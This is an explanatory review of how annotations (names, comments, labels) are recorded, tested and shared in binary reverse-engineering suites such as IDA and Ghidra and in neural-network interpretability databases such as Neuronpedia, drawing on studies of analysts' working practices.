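# Shared annotation databases in binary reverse engineering and neural network interpretability

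## What do analysts of programs and of neural networks write down, and where is it kept?

Reverse engineering, in computing, is the study of a finished program without its source code. Security analysts use it on malicious software and on commercial products that may contain flaws, and maintainers use it on old systems whose source code has been lost. *SoK* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to the military and industrial study of captured equipment in the mid-twentieth century, and its standard definition for software to a 1990 paper by Chikofsky and Cross. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a related problem. Its researchers try to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out. The network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training rather than written by a person.

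Programs and neural networks are too large for one person to keep in mind, so analysts work through them piece by piece and attach a note, called an annotation, to each piece they think they understand. An annotation can be a name, a comment, a type, or a short description. The software that displays the program or network also stores the annotations, so that a colleague can start from them.

### What compilation removes

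Programmers write source code in a language such as C, naming functions and variables, grouping related data into structures and leaving comments for each other. A compiler translates this text into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and stores it in a file called a binary. The processor doesn't need names or comments, so most of them are discarded. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", lists variable names, custom data structures, class hierarchies and the usual shapes of loops and branches among the losses. To optimise the program, the compiler may also copy a short function into every place that calls it, write out a loop's body several times to save jumps, or delete instructions that cannot affect the result. Many different source texts can compile to the same machine code, so no tool can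 work out the original from the binary alone. In practice, the aim is to produce code that behaves as the binary does and that a person can read.

A compiler can include a symbol table, which lists the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and, if the programmer asks for it, debugging information, which links machine code to source lines, variable names and data structures. Software makers commonly remove both before release, a step known as stripping. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023) says this is usually done to make files smaller, protect intellectual property or, for malware, resist analysis. In that paper's example, a function named rtp_sess_ssrc in the source keeps its name after compilation and decompilation, but its parameter becomes param_1. After stripping, the function is named FUN_00100d30, which only repeats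 its address. In a larger example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), names such as deadlock_search and change_victim suggest that the code finds and breaks deadlocks in a database. Without symbols, the analyst sees sub_FFB80 and sub_100390 instead.

Disassemblers and decompilers partly reverse compilation. A disassembler reads the bytes and prints them as assembly language, one processor instruction per line. A decompiler rewrites the instructions in an intermediate form that does not depend on the processor, then traces how data moves and which instructions can follow which. It matches the resulting graph against familiar patterns such as loops and if-statements, infers types, and prints something close to C. Kohli and colleagues consider these classical tools faithful to what the program executes but brittle, because heavily optimised or deliberately obscured code comes out full of awkward jumps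 and fragmented types.

*Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) prints three forms of a function that prepares a bitmap image in memory, which illustrate what a decompiler restores. The source contains the line `pb->height = abs(h)`. In the decompiler's version, the function is sub_401580, its arguments are a1, a2 and a3, and the same line reads `*(int *)(a1 + 4) = abs32(a3)`, which stores the absolute value of the third argument four bytes past the location that the first one points to. This version keeps all the arithmetic but doesn't show that the number is a height. In the third form, the arguments are named img, w and h, and the line becomes `*(int *)(img + 4) = abs32(h)`. This is clearer, but the line will still refer to "four bytes past img" instead of "the image's height" until somebody also describes the structure's layout.

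Memory layout can also be misleading. In an example from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), the compiler adds one unused byte after an array so that the next item starts at a convenient address, and the decompiler cannot determine that the byte isn't part of the array. Some of a decompiler's output is therefore already interpretation before an analyst annotates it.

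### The project database

Analysts usually work in a reverse-engineering suite, which combines disassembler, decompiler and annotation tools. Two of the best known are IDA Pro, made by Hex-Rays, and Ghidra, which is open source. Each suite saves work on a binary in a project database. Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #174* describes IDA's database as a container of several files. One holds names, comments, function boundaries and other facts that IDA extracted or the user added. Another holds type definitions. A third holds a copy of all the data loaded from the binary, with IDA's own markings, so anyone who receives the database gets both the notes and the data they describe. This third file is typically four to five times the size of the original binary.

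Almost every entry in such a database is attached to an address, the number that gives a location in the program's memory. A name is text attached to an address. In an example from Ghidra's help pages, once the address 0x103f2d has the name printf, Ghidra displays the instruction "call 0x103f2d" as "call printf".

The database also stores cross-references, which are links from one place in the program to another. According to Ghidra's *Forward References*, each link has a source, a destination and a type, which records whether the instruction reads the destination, writes to it, calls it or jumps to it. To find what calls a given function, analysts follow the links backward. A listing in Hex-Rays' *MIPS Processor* shows some of the calls to an unnamed function, sub_400838, beside the function itself. One comes from 60 bytes into sub_400700 and another from sub_400778.

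An invented case shows how names and cross-references work together. An analyst opens a stripped program and meets this line in the decompiler:

`if (sub_40F880(v3, v7, 4096) < 0) return -1;`

The function at 40F880 has no label describing its purpose. The analyst opens it and finds calls to the operating system's routines for opening, reading and closing a file. The names of these routines survived stripping because the program needs them to find the routines in a shared library. The function's second argument receives the bytes, and the third limits how many are read. The analyst renames the function read_file (Ghidra does not allow spaces in names) and names its parameters path, buffer and max_size.

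The rename adds one name at one address to the database and leaves the program unchanged. The suite looks up that name wherever it displays a reference to 40F880, so all the calls change on screen together. The list of cross-references might show eleven calls. In one, the first argument is the text "settings.ini", so the function containing the call now looks like the one that loads the settings. In another, the buffer goes straight to an unnamed function that combines each byte with a key, which suggests that the file is encrypted. The analyst can name each of these functions in turn, which makes their callers easier to read as well. Errors spread the same way. If the function at 40F880 sometimes reads from a network connection rather than a file, its name is misleading in all eleven calls.

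The analyst can check the name by running the program in a debugger, which suites such as Ghidra include. The debugger halts the program at a chosen address, called a breakpoint, and displays memory and the processor's registers. A breakpoint at 40F880 lets the analyst see which file path the caller passed and whether the buffer afterwards holds that file's bytes. A few runs support the name but do not prove it for every input, though the analyst can read the code for the cases the runs missed.

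Ghidra also records some provenance, meaning where an annotation came from. It distinguishes names that a user typed, names imported with the program or its libraries, names from automatic analysis, and default names built from an address. A history lists additions, removals and renamings, with the user and the date, but has no column for the reason. An analyst who wants colleagues to know why 40F880 is named read_file has to explain it in a comment. *The IDA Pro Book* recommends good names, types and detailed comments because they help the analyst remember the work and help whoever uses it next.

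### Neurons, features and labels

A large language model is a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer takes a list of numbers for each token and computes a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is one number, high for some inputs and low or zero for others.

Most neurons are hard to name because they have more than one meaning (researchers call them polysemantic). The same neuron might respond to legal citations, Korean text and the ends of lists, so a short name for it would be either wrong or uninformative. Neurons are still a natural thing to annotate because each has a definite place, like a function in a binary, and anyone with a copy of the model can find neuron 300 of layer 5. Researchers have annotated them in bulk. Neuronpedia is an open-source platform and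 public database for interpretability research, and its *Introduction* counts 8.6 million neurons from ten models on the site.

The leading explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition. A model has to represent many more concepts than a layer has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, called a direction, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. Superposition does not hold for every neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neurons with a single meaning can sit in the same layer as mixed ones, perhaps because the network reserves them for its most important or most frequent concepts.

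If concepts are directions, the analyst needs a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It has two halves. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, and computes a much longer list, f, whose entries are zero or positive. The decoder tries to rebuild x from f by adding up fixed directions, one per entry, each multiplied by its value in f. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

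‖x − decode(f)‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),  where f = encode(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the total activity in f multiplied by a constant λ. Suppose the layer has two neurons and the pattern x = (3, 4) occurs often. An autoencoder whose directions, each of length one, run along the two neurons rebuilds x perfectly with the values 3 and 4, and its penalty is 7λ. One that has learned a direction pointing at (3, 4) needs only the value 5, the length of x, and its penalty is 5λ. Over many examples, training therefore favours directions that match recurring patterns and leaves most of f at zero for any one token. *Position* (2025) describes a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of f.

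Each entry of f, together with its direction, is a feature, and the full set of features from one autoencoder is its dictionary. Transformer Circuits Thread, the publication series of Anthropic's interpretability team, describes the result as an approximate breakdown in which a few active features from a large pool account for most of the layer's activity on any given token. Researchers differ on how meaningful the features are. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls them highly monosemantic (having a single meaning). *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) is more careful and finds only that they often correspond to something recognisable, such as a specific token or a grammatical structure. The more careful claim fits the formula better, because the formula rewards accuracy and sparsity and has no term for human concepts.

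Features in a neural network also start without names. Training gives each feature only a position in a list and a direction, so somebody has to label it by looking at the texts that activate it and describing what they share. Language models wrote the labels for many features on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that software showed GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked what the feature was about. Visitors can vote on a label, write a rival one, leave comments, or enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature.

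Neuronpedia has a page, called a feature dashboard, for feature 15291 in a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 17 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example. The feature's label is "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models". GPT-4o mini wrote the label at the request of a bot, and nobody has commented on the page. The feature is active on 0.012 per cent of tokens. The page also lists the words that the feature makes more likely as the model's next output. Nearly all are forms of "explain" and "explanation", and none mention machine learning. The label may still correctly describe the texts that activate the feature, or it may be too narrow.

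A second Neuronpedia record, labelled "documentation links and related topics", lists "Introduction" and "Installation" among the words the feature promotes and "documentation" itself among those it suppresses. Plausibly, the feature becomes active where documentation has just been mentioned and promotes the headings likely to follow. What activates a feature and what the feature then does can therefore need different labels, and a reader given a single line of text has to guess which one it describes. This is less of a problem for a function's name, because the function's inputs and effects appear in the same code.

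### The two records compared

| | Compiled program | Neural network with a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Unit annotated | A function, variable, data item or instruction | A feature: one direction in the activations of one layer |
| Identifier | An address, such as 40F880 | Model, dictionary and index, such as llama3.1-8b@17-llamascope-res-32k:15291 |
| Given or learned | Given by the file, although the suite infers some boundaries | Learned when researchers train the autoencoder |
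| How a claim is tested | Read the code; stop the program at a breakpoint and inspect memory | Try new text and watch the feature; strengthen or weaken the feature and watch the output |
| Who usually writes it | An analyst, on top of imported and automatic names | A language model; people can add, vote and comment |

The second and third rows matter most for anyone who hopes to build on another person's notes. Everyone who opens a given file finds the same function at 40F880, so two analysts who have never spoken can compare notes on it. If one of them loads the program at a different base address, Ghidra moves the names along with the code unless the user has pinned them. Even a mistaken name is still attached to the right function, where the next reader can correct it.

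Nothing in the model fixes a feature's index, which belongs to one training run of one dictionary. Training usually starts from random numbers, and reordering the features doesn't change the result of the formula above, so which feature gets the number 15291 is a matter of chance. If a second team trains its own autoencoder on the same layer of the same model, there is no reason to expect its feature 15291 to match the first team's. The feature that the first team labelled may be elsewhere in the new list, split into several features, or absent. Neuronpedia's identifiers therefore name the dictionary as well as the model. Interpretability researchers have had to choose between neurons, which keep their numbers as long as the model's weights stay the same, and features, which a short label is more likely to fit.

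## How do reverse engineers form, record and revise hypotheses?

Before entering a name such as read_file, an analyst notices something in the code, guesses at an explanation and perhaps checks the guess. Evidence about this reasoning is fairly thin. *reAnalyst* (2024) notes that research on the practice of reverse engineering rests mostly on interviews and surveys. A few researchers have also watched analysts work or logged what they did on screen, which can capture steps that people leave out when they describe their own habits.

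Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) interviewed and observed 16 analysts by video for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*. The sessions took place between October 2018 and January 2019, and each analyst had at least three years' experience. They asked each analyst to pick a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeat the work with the same tools while sharing their screen. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, although the original work had taken from several hours to weeks. Three analysts could not show confidential work and used a practice program instead.

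This design captures real programs and habits, but the analysts already knew how each job had turned out. The paper also notes that an analyst who did not mention a behaviour may still practise it, so its counts, all out of 16, are best read as minimums.

### Overview, scanning and experiment

Votipka and colleagues divide the work into three phases.

| Phase | Aim | Common methods (number of analysts) |
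|---|---|---|
| Overview | Learn roughly what the program does and which parts deserve attention | List the program's text strings and its calls to system and library functions (15); run it and watch (7) |
| Sub-component scanning | Skim selected functions and guess what they do | Look for revealing calls and strings (15), familiar arrangements of loops and branches (13), constants (11) |
| Focused experimentation | Settle one specific question | Run the code under chosen conditions (13); read line by line (9); rewrite the code in a high-level language and compare results (8) |

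The last two phases form a loop. The result of an experiment changes what the analyst believes about a function, which suggests new places to scan and new questions to test. The analyst repeats the loop until they meet their goal, such as finding a flaw or describing what a piece of malware does.

Analysts use the overview mainly to choose where to look. Fourteen relied on experience to do so. One, who looks for flaws in iPhone apps, goes through a list of system functions that app developers tend to misuse. Another ran a program, saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, and searched the disassembly for the pop-up's text because the licence check was probably nearby. When experience doesn't help, analysts use simple rules. One starts with the largest functions, as long as she can tell the program's own code from library code. Another avoids any function with a hundred cross-references,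 since it is probably an error check that the compiler added.

Such rules save their users time. The rule about cross-references is less helpful for a shared database, because naming a function with a hundred callers would clarify the most code elsewhere.

During scanning, reverse engineers base most of their guesses on beacons, which are familiar patterns that suggest what code does without a line-by-line reading. The term comes from research on how programmers read source code. One malware analyst saw the addresses of several well-known websites, calls that open a network connection, and a return value that was non-zero on success. He had seen this combination before and concluded that the malware was checking whether the infected machine was online. Programmers reading source code depend heavily on variable names as beacons and struggle without them. Reverse engineers have learned to also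 use other signs, including the shape of the branches, the instructions a compiler prefers, and whether a function runs before or after the main one.

Another participant thought an encryption function in a piece of malware was probably Blowfish, a published cipher. He downloaded an open-source version of Blowfish and compared its structure with that of the malware's function. The structures could be similar even if the malware's author had made a small change, so he also ran both versions on a file containing only zeros and compared the results. Matching output would support the name "Blowfish", but if the output differed, either the author had modified the cipher or the guess was wrong, and the analyst would go back to scanning.

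Analysts also stop experiments early when a new beacon makes them unnecessary. One was reading a short function line by line in a card-game program when he noticed values running from 0 to 51 and a variable called "hold". He decided that the function reset a deck of cards for poker, stopped reading and returned to the code that called it. He was probably right, and stopping early was efficient, but a name based on his conclusion would rest on recognition and a partial reading. In a project database, that name would look as certain as the Blowfish analyst's, which would have a test behind it.

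### Loops and wrong turns

Bryant (2012), in *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations*, describes the reasoning in smaller steps. He recorded four people thinking aloud as they worked on Angler, a practice program that accepts a user name only with a matching serial number. They had to find the code that checks the number and work out how to generate valid ones. He sorted their remarks into seven activities that form a cycle: setting a goal, planning, acting, taking in information, interpreting it, updating what one knows, and forming a hypothesis. The next goal is often to confirm or refute that hypothesis.

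People who could not form a hypothesis tended to wander through the code. One participant stepped from the program into Windows system code without noticing, saw text about user profiles, and took it to mean that the program read its serial number from a profile. The participant spent most of the session on a system routine unrelated to the serial number.

The cycle is a reasonable description of what analysts do, but the evidence for its order is weak. The participants averaged only 1.5 years of reverse engineering experience, and none finished the task. A computer error destroyed one recording and Bryant excluded another because it showed too little progress, so the figures for how often one activity follows another come from two people. He compared these two with a chi-squared test and took the high result (about 202, against a threshold of about 64) as evidence that they shared one process.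 This seems backwards, because the statistic adds up the differences between the two people, so a high value suggests that their processes differed.

Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad, in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, found no common order either. They watched 12 analysts from one large company, each with at least two years' experience, work for up to two hours on a small program that controlled whether a device unlocked. The analysts thought aloud as they worked in IDA Pro, where they could read the code but not run it. The program had a deliberate flaw that let anyone unlock the device without a valid password by starting the program with more than five command-line arguments. Four of the analysts found the flaw. All 12 moved constantly between activities much like those in the Angler study, and the researchers could not identify clear phases.

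Some of the apparent conflict with the three-phase account comes from method. People have trouble recalling steps that led nowhere, as Nyre-Yu and colleagues point out, so an analyst who describes a finished job will probably make it sound tidier than it was. Their own task had the opposite bias, because the program was small and came with a written description of what it should do, which left less need for an overview. In both accounts, analysts alternate between guessing and checking. A name in a database may therefore record an early guess, a later correction or a tested conclusion, depending on when the analyst last edited it.

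The researchers also counted 263 remarks or actions in which the 12 analysts formed a hypothesis and 145 in which they tested or assessed one. These counts don't show that nearly half the hypotheses went untested, because checking may be harder to talk about than guessing. The rules also kept the analysts from running the program, which 11 of the 12 said they would have done to answer certain questions.

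### What analysts write down

Reverse engineers routinely annotate as they work. Of the 16 analysts Votipka and colleagues interviewed, 14 renamed variables, 14 took notes, and eight reconstructed data structures by working out what each part of a block of memory held. A malware analyst described a real case like the read_file example, in which he renamed the function so that he would recognise it next time.

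Much of this writing helps the writer's own memory. One analyst estimated that he could keep two operations on a variable in his head and would write down anything longer. Experts Bryant interviewed described replacing a hundred or so instructions with a label such as "decryption routine" and then thinking about the label instead. The analysts in the device-unlocking study forgot things even within two hours. Eleven went back to the task description at least once, and three went back six times.

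All 12 of those analysts renamed functions or variables, and annotation made up 176 of roughly 1,620 remarks and actions, about one in nine. Five also kept separate notes on paper or in a text file. Two used these notes for calculations, and the other three used them to sketch how the whole program worked. A colleague who received only the IDA database would have seen the new names but not those sketches.

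Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, in *RE-Mind*, logged 72 people for a total of 272 hours as they solved two exercises on a website built to resemble a disassembler. The site blurred everything except the basic block (a run of instructions with no branch inside it) under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could measure how long each person looked at each block. The 33 experts took 92 minutes on average, and the 39 novices took 340. Experts were also better at ignoring code, dismissing about 22 per cent of the blocks after a single look of under two seconds, compared with 7 per cent for novices.

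The results for annotation were less clear. Experts wrote more comments than novices (24 vs. 11) and renamed more variables (19 vs. 7) and functions (12 vs. 2). None of these differences was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.4 to 0.6), and differences of this size would often arise by chance.

It is also unclear whether the figures are averages per person or group totals. The paper calls them averages but then refers to "all the expert sessions", and the test results fit totals better. For function renames, the t value (the difference between the groups divided by its standard error) was 0.7. If experts had averaged ten more renames each, that value would imply a standard deviation of about 60 renames between people, although the two programs had only 20 functions altogether. If the figures are totals, the 33 experts wrote fewer than one comment each on average, and the study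 contains too little annotation to show whether annotating helps.

Mantovani and colleagues suspect instead that names and comments would prove useful in larger programs, and perhaps in teams. Their two programs had only 155 basic blocks in total, and each person worked alone. This plausibly explains why annotation did not distinguish fast people from slow ones. It does not explain a low rate of annotation, if the rate was low, because the analysts in the device-unlocking study also worked alone on a small program and all of them renamed things.

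The tools may account for some of the contrast. Those analysts had IDA's decompiler, where a new name makes a C-like line easier to read, whereas the *RE-Mind* site offered only assembly. However, two of the 12 worked only in assembly and still renamed things. The definition of an expert also complicates the contrast. *RE-Mind* counted everyone who finished within 172 minutes as an expert, because that was the time of the slowest person who reported reverse engineering often. The comparison is therefore partly between quick and slow people, and writing comments takes time.

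The website study measured how quickly people finished their own exercises, so it could not detect whether their annotations would help the next reader. A better test would give new analysts either an unannotated database or one that someone else had annotated, and would vary the size of the program.

Because annotation is common, Votipka and colleagues recommend that tools let analysts add names and notes to any output, learn from what they add, and apply it to similar code. Suites already repeat a name wherever the same address appears. Suppose an analyst gives the name "socket" to a variable that receives the result of one system call and is then passed to another. A tool that had learned from this could also suggest "socket" in other functions where a variable passes between the same two calls.

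The closest tool they knew of was DREAM++, a decompiler that picks meaningful variable names by fixed rules and does not learn from its user. They expect such learning to be difficult because the right name can depend on small details of context, and they say all their guidelines still need validation. A tool given only the name must also infer which details of the code led the analyst to choose it. If the name is wrong, the tool may copy the mistake into functions the analyst has never opened.

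### What a name leaves out

An analyst's doubt about a hypothesis can be lost when the hypothesis is recorded as a label. One Angler participant found the text "Cyclops" in the program and wondered whether it was stored there or came from a file. The participant followed the cross-references to a function that seemed to set up a dialog window, labelled it "initializeDialog", and later used the label to decide where to place a breakpoint. In the transcript that Bryant prints, the participant plans to stop the program after "what I think is initialize dialog". The label omits "what I think is", so anyone who opened the database afterwards would see a plain statement about what the function does.

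The evidence for a name is missing too. Fourteen of the 16 analysts who retold their work had to transfer information by hand between the tool that displays code and the tool that runs it. An analyst who confirms a guess in a debugger therefore sees the evidence in one tool and types the name in another. Unless the analyst adds a comment, a colleague cannot tell whether the name is based on one run of the program, a careful reading of the code or a resemblance to something the analyst saw years ago. If the program later behaves unexpectedly, the colleague has to repeat the work to find out how far to trust the name.

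Rejected hypotheses leave even less of a record. One vulnerability researcher noticed that a program set aside memory for a variable x, called a function named id_alloc, and then read x. If id_alloc could finish without writing to x, the program would read whatever happened to be in memory, which might be an exploitable flaw. He traced the four paths through the function and found that two wrote to x and the other two returned −1, which makes the main function exit before reading x. He had found no flaw, and there is no obvious name that would record that result. The next person to look for flaws will probably notice the same pattern and trace the same four paths.

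A comment could prevent this. In an invented example, the researcher might write beside id_alloc: "Possible uninitialised read of x. Ruled out: two paths write x, two return −1 and main exits. Checked by reading, not by running." This takes a minute to write and records the suspicion, the outcome and the method. If a later version of main stopped exiting on −1, a reader of the comment would know that the old conclusion no longer held.

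Free text is less suited to recording how conclusions depend on each other. If an analyst names a function load_settings because it calls read_file, and the name read_file later turns out to be wrong, someone should recheck the name load_settings. A cross-reference records the call, but not that the name read_file was a reason for choosing load_settings, and a function may call many others that did not influence its name.

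Analysts have little incentive to write any of this down. The experts Bryant interviewed said finishing quickly mattered more than understanding a program in great detail, because their time was expensive and a client was paying for it. Henry and Peterson (2020) interviewed experienced reverse engineers in digital forensics for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering*. These analysts had difficulty managing hypotheses, organising results and reporting findings. Analysts who struggle to track their own hypotheses are unlikely to leave a clear account of them for others. The interviewees also worked under severe time pressure, often on isolated networks and with limited ability to share files.

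### Recording the steps automatically

If analysts are too busy to write down their reasoning, software might capture some of it as they work. Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) did this in *Decomperson* as a by-product of measuring understanding. They asked people to write source code that compiles to exactly the same instructions as a given program, which they call perfect decompilation. When a participant presses a button, a server compiles the code with the original compiler and settings and shows, usually within two seconds, which instructions still differ. Attempts that don't match exactly get a score based on how many lines of assembly the two versions share.

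In November 2020 the researchers ran a 24-hour competition with 23 programs in five languages. More than 150 people submitted over 35,000 versions of their code, and more than 300 attempts ended in a perfect match. Each version is in effect a precise hypothesis about what a function does, stored with the result of its test. The collection includes the failed versions as well as the successful ones, so a researcher can follow how someone's understanding changed.

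An exact match is a much stricter test of understanding than a plausible name. The description "this function averages a list" leaves open what happens when the list is empty, but source code must specify it. Variable names do not survive compilation, however, so a solution that uses a and b scores as well as one that uses height and width. The method therefore tests knowledge of what the code does but not of what it is for, which is most of what a name conveys. Burk and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not measure skill in choosing which functions to study, and that someone who fully understands a function can lose time getting the compiler to produce identical instructions.

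Henry and Peterson (2020) present SensorRE as the first analytic provenance tool for reverse engineers, meaning a tool that records the steps an analyst took to reach a conclusion. It works inside an existing analysis program, captures the analyst's actions automatically, and displays them as a graph and a storyboard. Such a graph can keep an abandoned line of investigation alongside the one that succeeded, which a list of current names cannot.

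The researchers tested the tool with users, including experts and graduate students, according to *Analytic Provenance for Software Reverse Engineers* (Henry, 2020). Participants found it easy to use, and it improved how they explored a program. Handing the history to a colleague is harder. A log can show that an analyst opened a function, followed two cross-references and typed a name, but it doesn't include the belief that connected those actions unless the analyst writes it down.

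Many reverse engineers say they do not use the automated tools built to help them, according to *A Qualitative Evaluation of Reverse Engineering Tool Usability* by Mattei, McLaughlin and colleagues. The 16 analysts who retold their work almost always chose tools that linked each result to a specific line of code. Fifteen listed a program's text strings inside the disassembler, where a few clicks lead to the code that uses them, and none used the separate command that prints the same strings without the links. To be adopted, a history of an analyst's reasoning would probably need to be just as easy to reach from the code, so that a reader who doubts the name read_file can open the evidence for it from the name itself.

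## How do teams share and merge annotations on the same binary?

On a team, the person who doubts the name read_file is often a colleague working on the same program at the same time. For *Investigating Collaboration in Software Reverse Engineering*, Wong (2022) interviewed eight experienced reverse engineers who worked for the US Department of Defense. In the projects they described, a lead gave each person part of the program, and an average job needed no more than three people. The parts call each other, so a name one analyst chooses can appear in code another is reading.

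Ordinary file sharing works badly for teams annotating the same binary. IDA keeps its database in a proprietary binary format, so analysts could not compare two edited copies line by line, as programmers do with source code. According to Eagle and Vidas in *Next Generation Collaborative Reversing with Ida Pro and CollabREate*, IDA users in 2008 could sit together at one workstation, take turns with a single file, or merge several copies by hand.

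### Sending every edit as it happens

Eagle and Vidas wrote CollabREate, an IDA plug-in that shares each edit as soon as an analyst makes it. IDA notifies plug-ins when its database changes. CollabREate turns each notification into a short message and sends it to a server, which forwards it to everyone else connected to the project. Each recipient's plug-in then makes the same change in the recipient's database without asking for confirmation.

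The analysts must all have the same binary, or the addresses will not match. CollabREate checks this with an MD5 hash, a short number computed from a file's contents. Different files almost never have the same hash unless someone deliberately constructs a match.

CollabREate shares individual edits, such as renaming a function, changing a comment, moving a function's boundary or patching a byte. It also shares edits made by scripts, because these trigger the same notifications as manual edits. An earlier plug-in, Pedram Amini's IDA Sync (2005), missed script edits because it shared only the edits that users made with its own key combinations.

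Analysts can limit what they send and accept. A novice might publish only comments, while an expert might publish everything and ignore what others send. Anyone planning drastic changes can fork the project into a separate branch that colleagues may join or ignore. Analysts can also label the current state as a checkpoint. IDA had no undo command at the time, so returning to a checkpoint meant reopening the original binary and having the server resend every update up to that point.

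In Eagle and Vidas's design, the latest update to reach a database replaces what was there, because nothing compares the two edits. They do not give a rule for conflicts.

IDArling, a later plug-in, also sent changes between IDA users in real time. Such plug-ins can break when Hex-Rays changes IDA's programming interface. Bonvicini (2020), in *Investigating IDA Lumina feature*, lists IDArling among several third-party tools for comparing binaries and collaborating, and notes that most were unmaintained and had stopped working when IDA 7 changed the interface.

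### Committing finished work

In *CROWDRE* (2012), the abstract of a talk at the Black Hat security conference, the security company CrowdStrike dismisses live distribution as an approach that had already failed, but gives no examples. Its alternative is based on the way programmers share source code. When analysts are satisfied with their work on one or more functions, they send a commit to a central server. The commit holds the functions' annotations, including comments, type definitions and prototypes, which declare a function's parameters and the type of value it returns. Colleagues find the commit by searching for the binary's hash and the function's position in the file.

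If two people commit different annotations for the same function, CrowdRE keeps both and each reader picks one, much as Neuronpedia lets visitors write competing labels for a feature. This preserves a minority interpretation that may turn out to be right. However, every reader has to compare the annotations for themselves, and colleagues who choose differently end up with different names in their databases.

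Ghidra Server, which comes with Ghidra, manages whole program files. As Wong describes it, an analyst checks out a file, annotates it and checks it back in with a comment, and colleagues then update their copies. The server logs each check-in's time, user and comment, and can show who has a file checked out. Wong's interviewees sometimes ran into conflicts when they checked in their work. They learned from these conflicts that two people had been doing the same job, and occasionally the team had to restore an earlier version.

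Four of the eight teams used Ghidra for their daily work. Two others had adopted it only to share project files and still disassembled programs in IDA. Running a second suite just for its server is inconvenient, so these two teams evidently valued a shared history.

Hex-Rays sells a similar add-on called IDA Teams. It originally needed a dedicated server, Vault, but Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.4 Release* announced in 2026 that Teams could use Git, the version-control system many programmers already use. Hex-Rays' setup guide, *Git*, recommends Git for new projects and calls Vault the legacy option. With Git, analysts commit changes on their own computers, even offline, then push them to a shared repository and pull their colleagues' changes.

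Git normally compares files as text, which would reveal little about an IDA database. IDA therefore has its own comparison, which lists renamed functions, updated types and new comments instead of altered bytes. According to Hex-Rays' *Teams*, IDA automatically merges changes that do not overlap, such as comments on different lines or new names at different addresses. When changes overlap, IDA opens a three-way merge view, which compares each person's version with the last one they had in common. The person merging can then see who changed what and decide how to resolve the conflict.

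Vault users can also keep one whole database and ignore every change in the other, using commands described in Hex-Rays' *Resolving conflicts*. An analyst who keeps their own database to settle one disputed name also loses the colleague's undisputed notes.

IDA 9.4 also added links to exact places in a database, which an analyst can paste into a chat, ticket or report. The links use positions relative to the start of the program, so they still work if someone loads it at a different base address. A reader can follow a link from a written explanation to the code, but not from a name back to its explanation.

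### Sharing between different suites

Colleagues who use different suites cannot open each other's databases. CollaRE, another tool that Wong describes, stores project files from Binary Ninja, Ghidra, IDA and three other programs, with a simple check-in and check-out system. It does not translate the files, so a colleague still needs the suite that produced a file to read it.

BinSync shares the annotations themselves through Git. Its developers observed that good decompilers all represent certain things, including function names and types, stack variables, structures, enumerations (lists of named constants) and comments. When an analyst names a function in Binary Ninja, a colleague can therefore receive the name in IDA. Support varied between decompilers, and in May 2024 the developers still described their Ghidra version as very early and told users to expect little beyond names and comments.

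Anything without a common representation across the suites is harder to share. BinSync's list doesn't include patched bytes or changed function boundaries, both of which CollabREate could send between copies of IDA. BinSync's readme doesn't specify which name is kept when names conflict, although Git's history should let a team recover an earlier one.

### Lumina

All these systems are built mainly for people working on the same binary. But many programs contain the same functions because they use the same libraries. Without a way to share annotations across binaries, analysts would have to name those functions again in each program. Lumina, a service Hex-Rays introduced with IDA 7.2, indexes annotations by function instead of by binary.

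According to Hex-Rays' *Overview*, IDA shares work by computing an MD5 hash of each function and pushing it to the server along with the function's name, prototype, comments, stack variables and a few other details. To look up a function, IDA sends only the hash, and the server returns any annotations it holds for that hash. The binary stays on the analyst's computer.

A hash of the function's exact bytes would rarely match across programs, because those bytes include addresses. In the instruction "call 0x103f2d" from the first section, for example, one byte means "call" on a common PC processor and the next four give the distance to the target. In another program the same target will probably be a different distance away. Bonvicini reverse engineered IDA to find out how it handles this. IDA goes through the function block by block, setting the parts that vary, such as addresses, to zero.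 It then computes the hash from the remaining code and a record of which parts it zeroed. He published this in 2020, but IDA probably still uses the method, because Hex-Rays' current tools label the hash a "calcrel hash" and calcrel is the name of the IDA routine he found doing the zeroing.

The match is therefore exact except for addresses. If a different compiler adds one instruction, the hash changes and Lumina finds no match, so recognising the function requires an approximate method. Ignoring addresses can also cause false matches. For example, two functions might check their arguments in the same way, but then one calls a routine that reads a file and the other calls one that writes a file. If the call's target is the only difference, both functions have the same hash, and a name such as checked_read, given to the first, would also appear on the second. Very short functions seem most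 likely to match falsely in this way, which may be why IDA skips functions under 32 bytes when a user pushes a whole database. It also skips functions that still have default names.

The public server keeps one current record for each hash. When a user pushes annotations for a function that already has some, the server scores the quality of both sets and replaces the old one only if the new one scores higher. Hex-Rays has not documented the formula, but an older help page says new annotations replace existing ones only when they are "better and more complete". In an example from Hex-Rays' *lumina-client Command Reference*, a function's score goes from 0 to 1445 when it receives a name, a prototype and display formats for several instructions, but the example doesn't show how much each part contributed.

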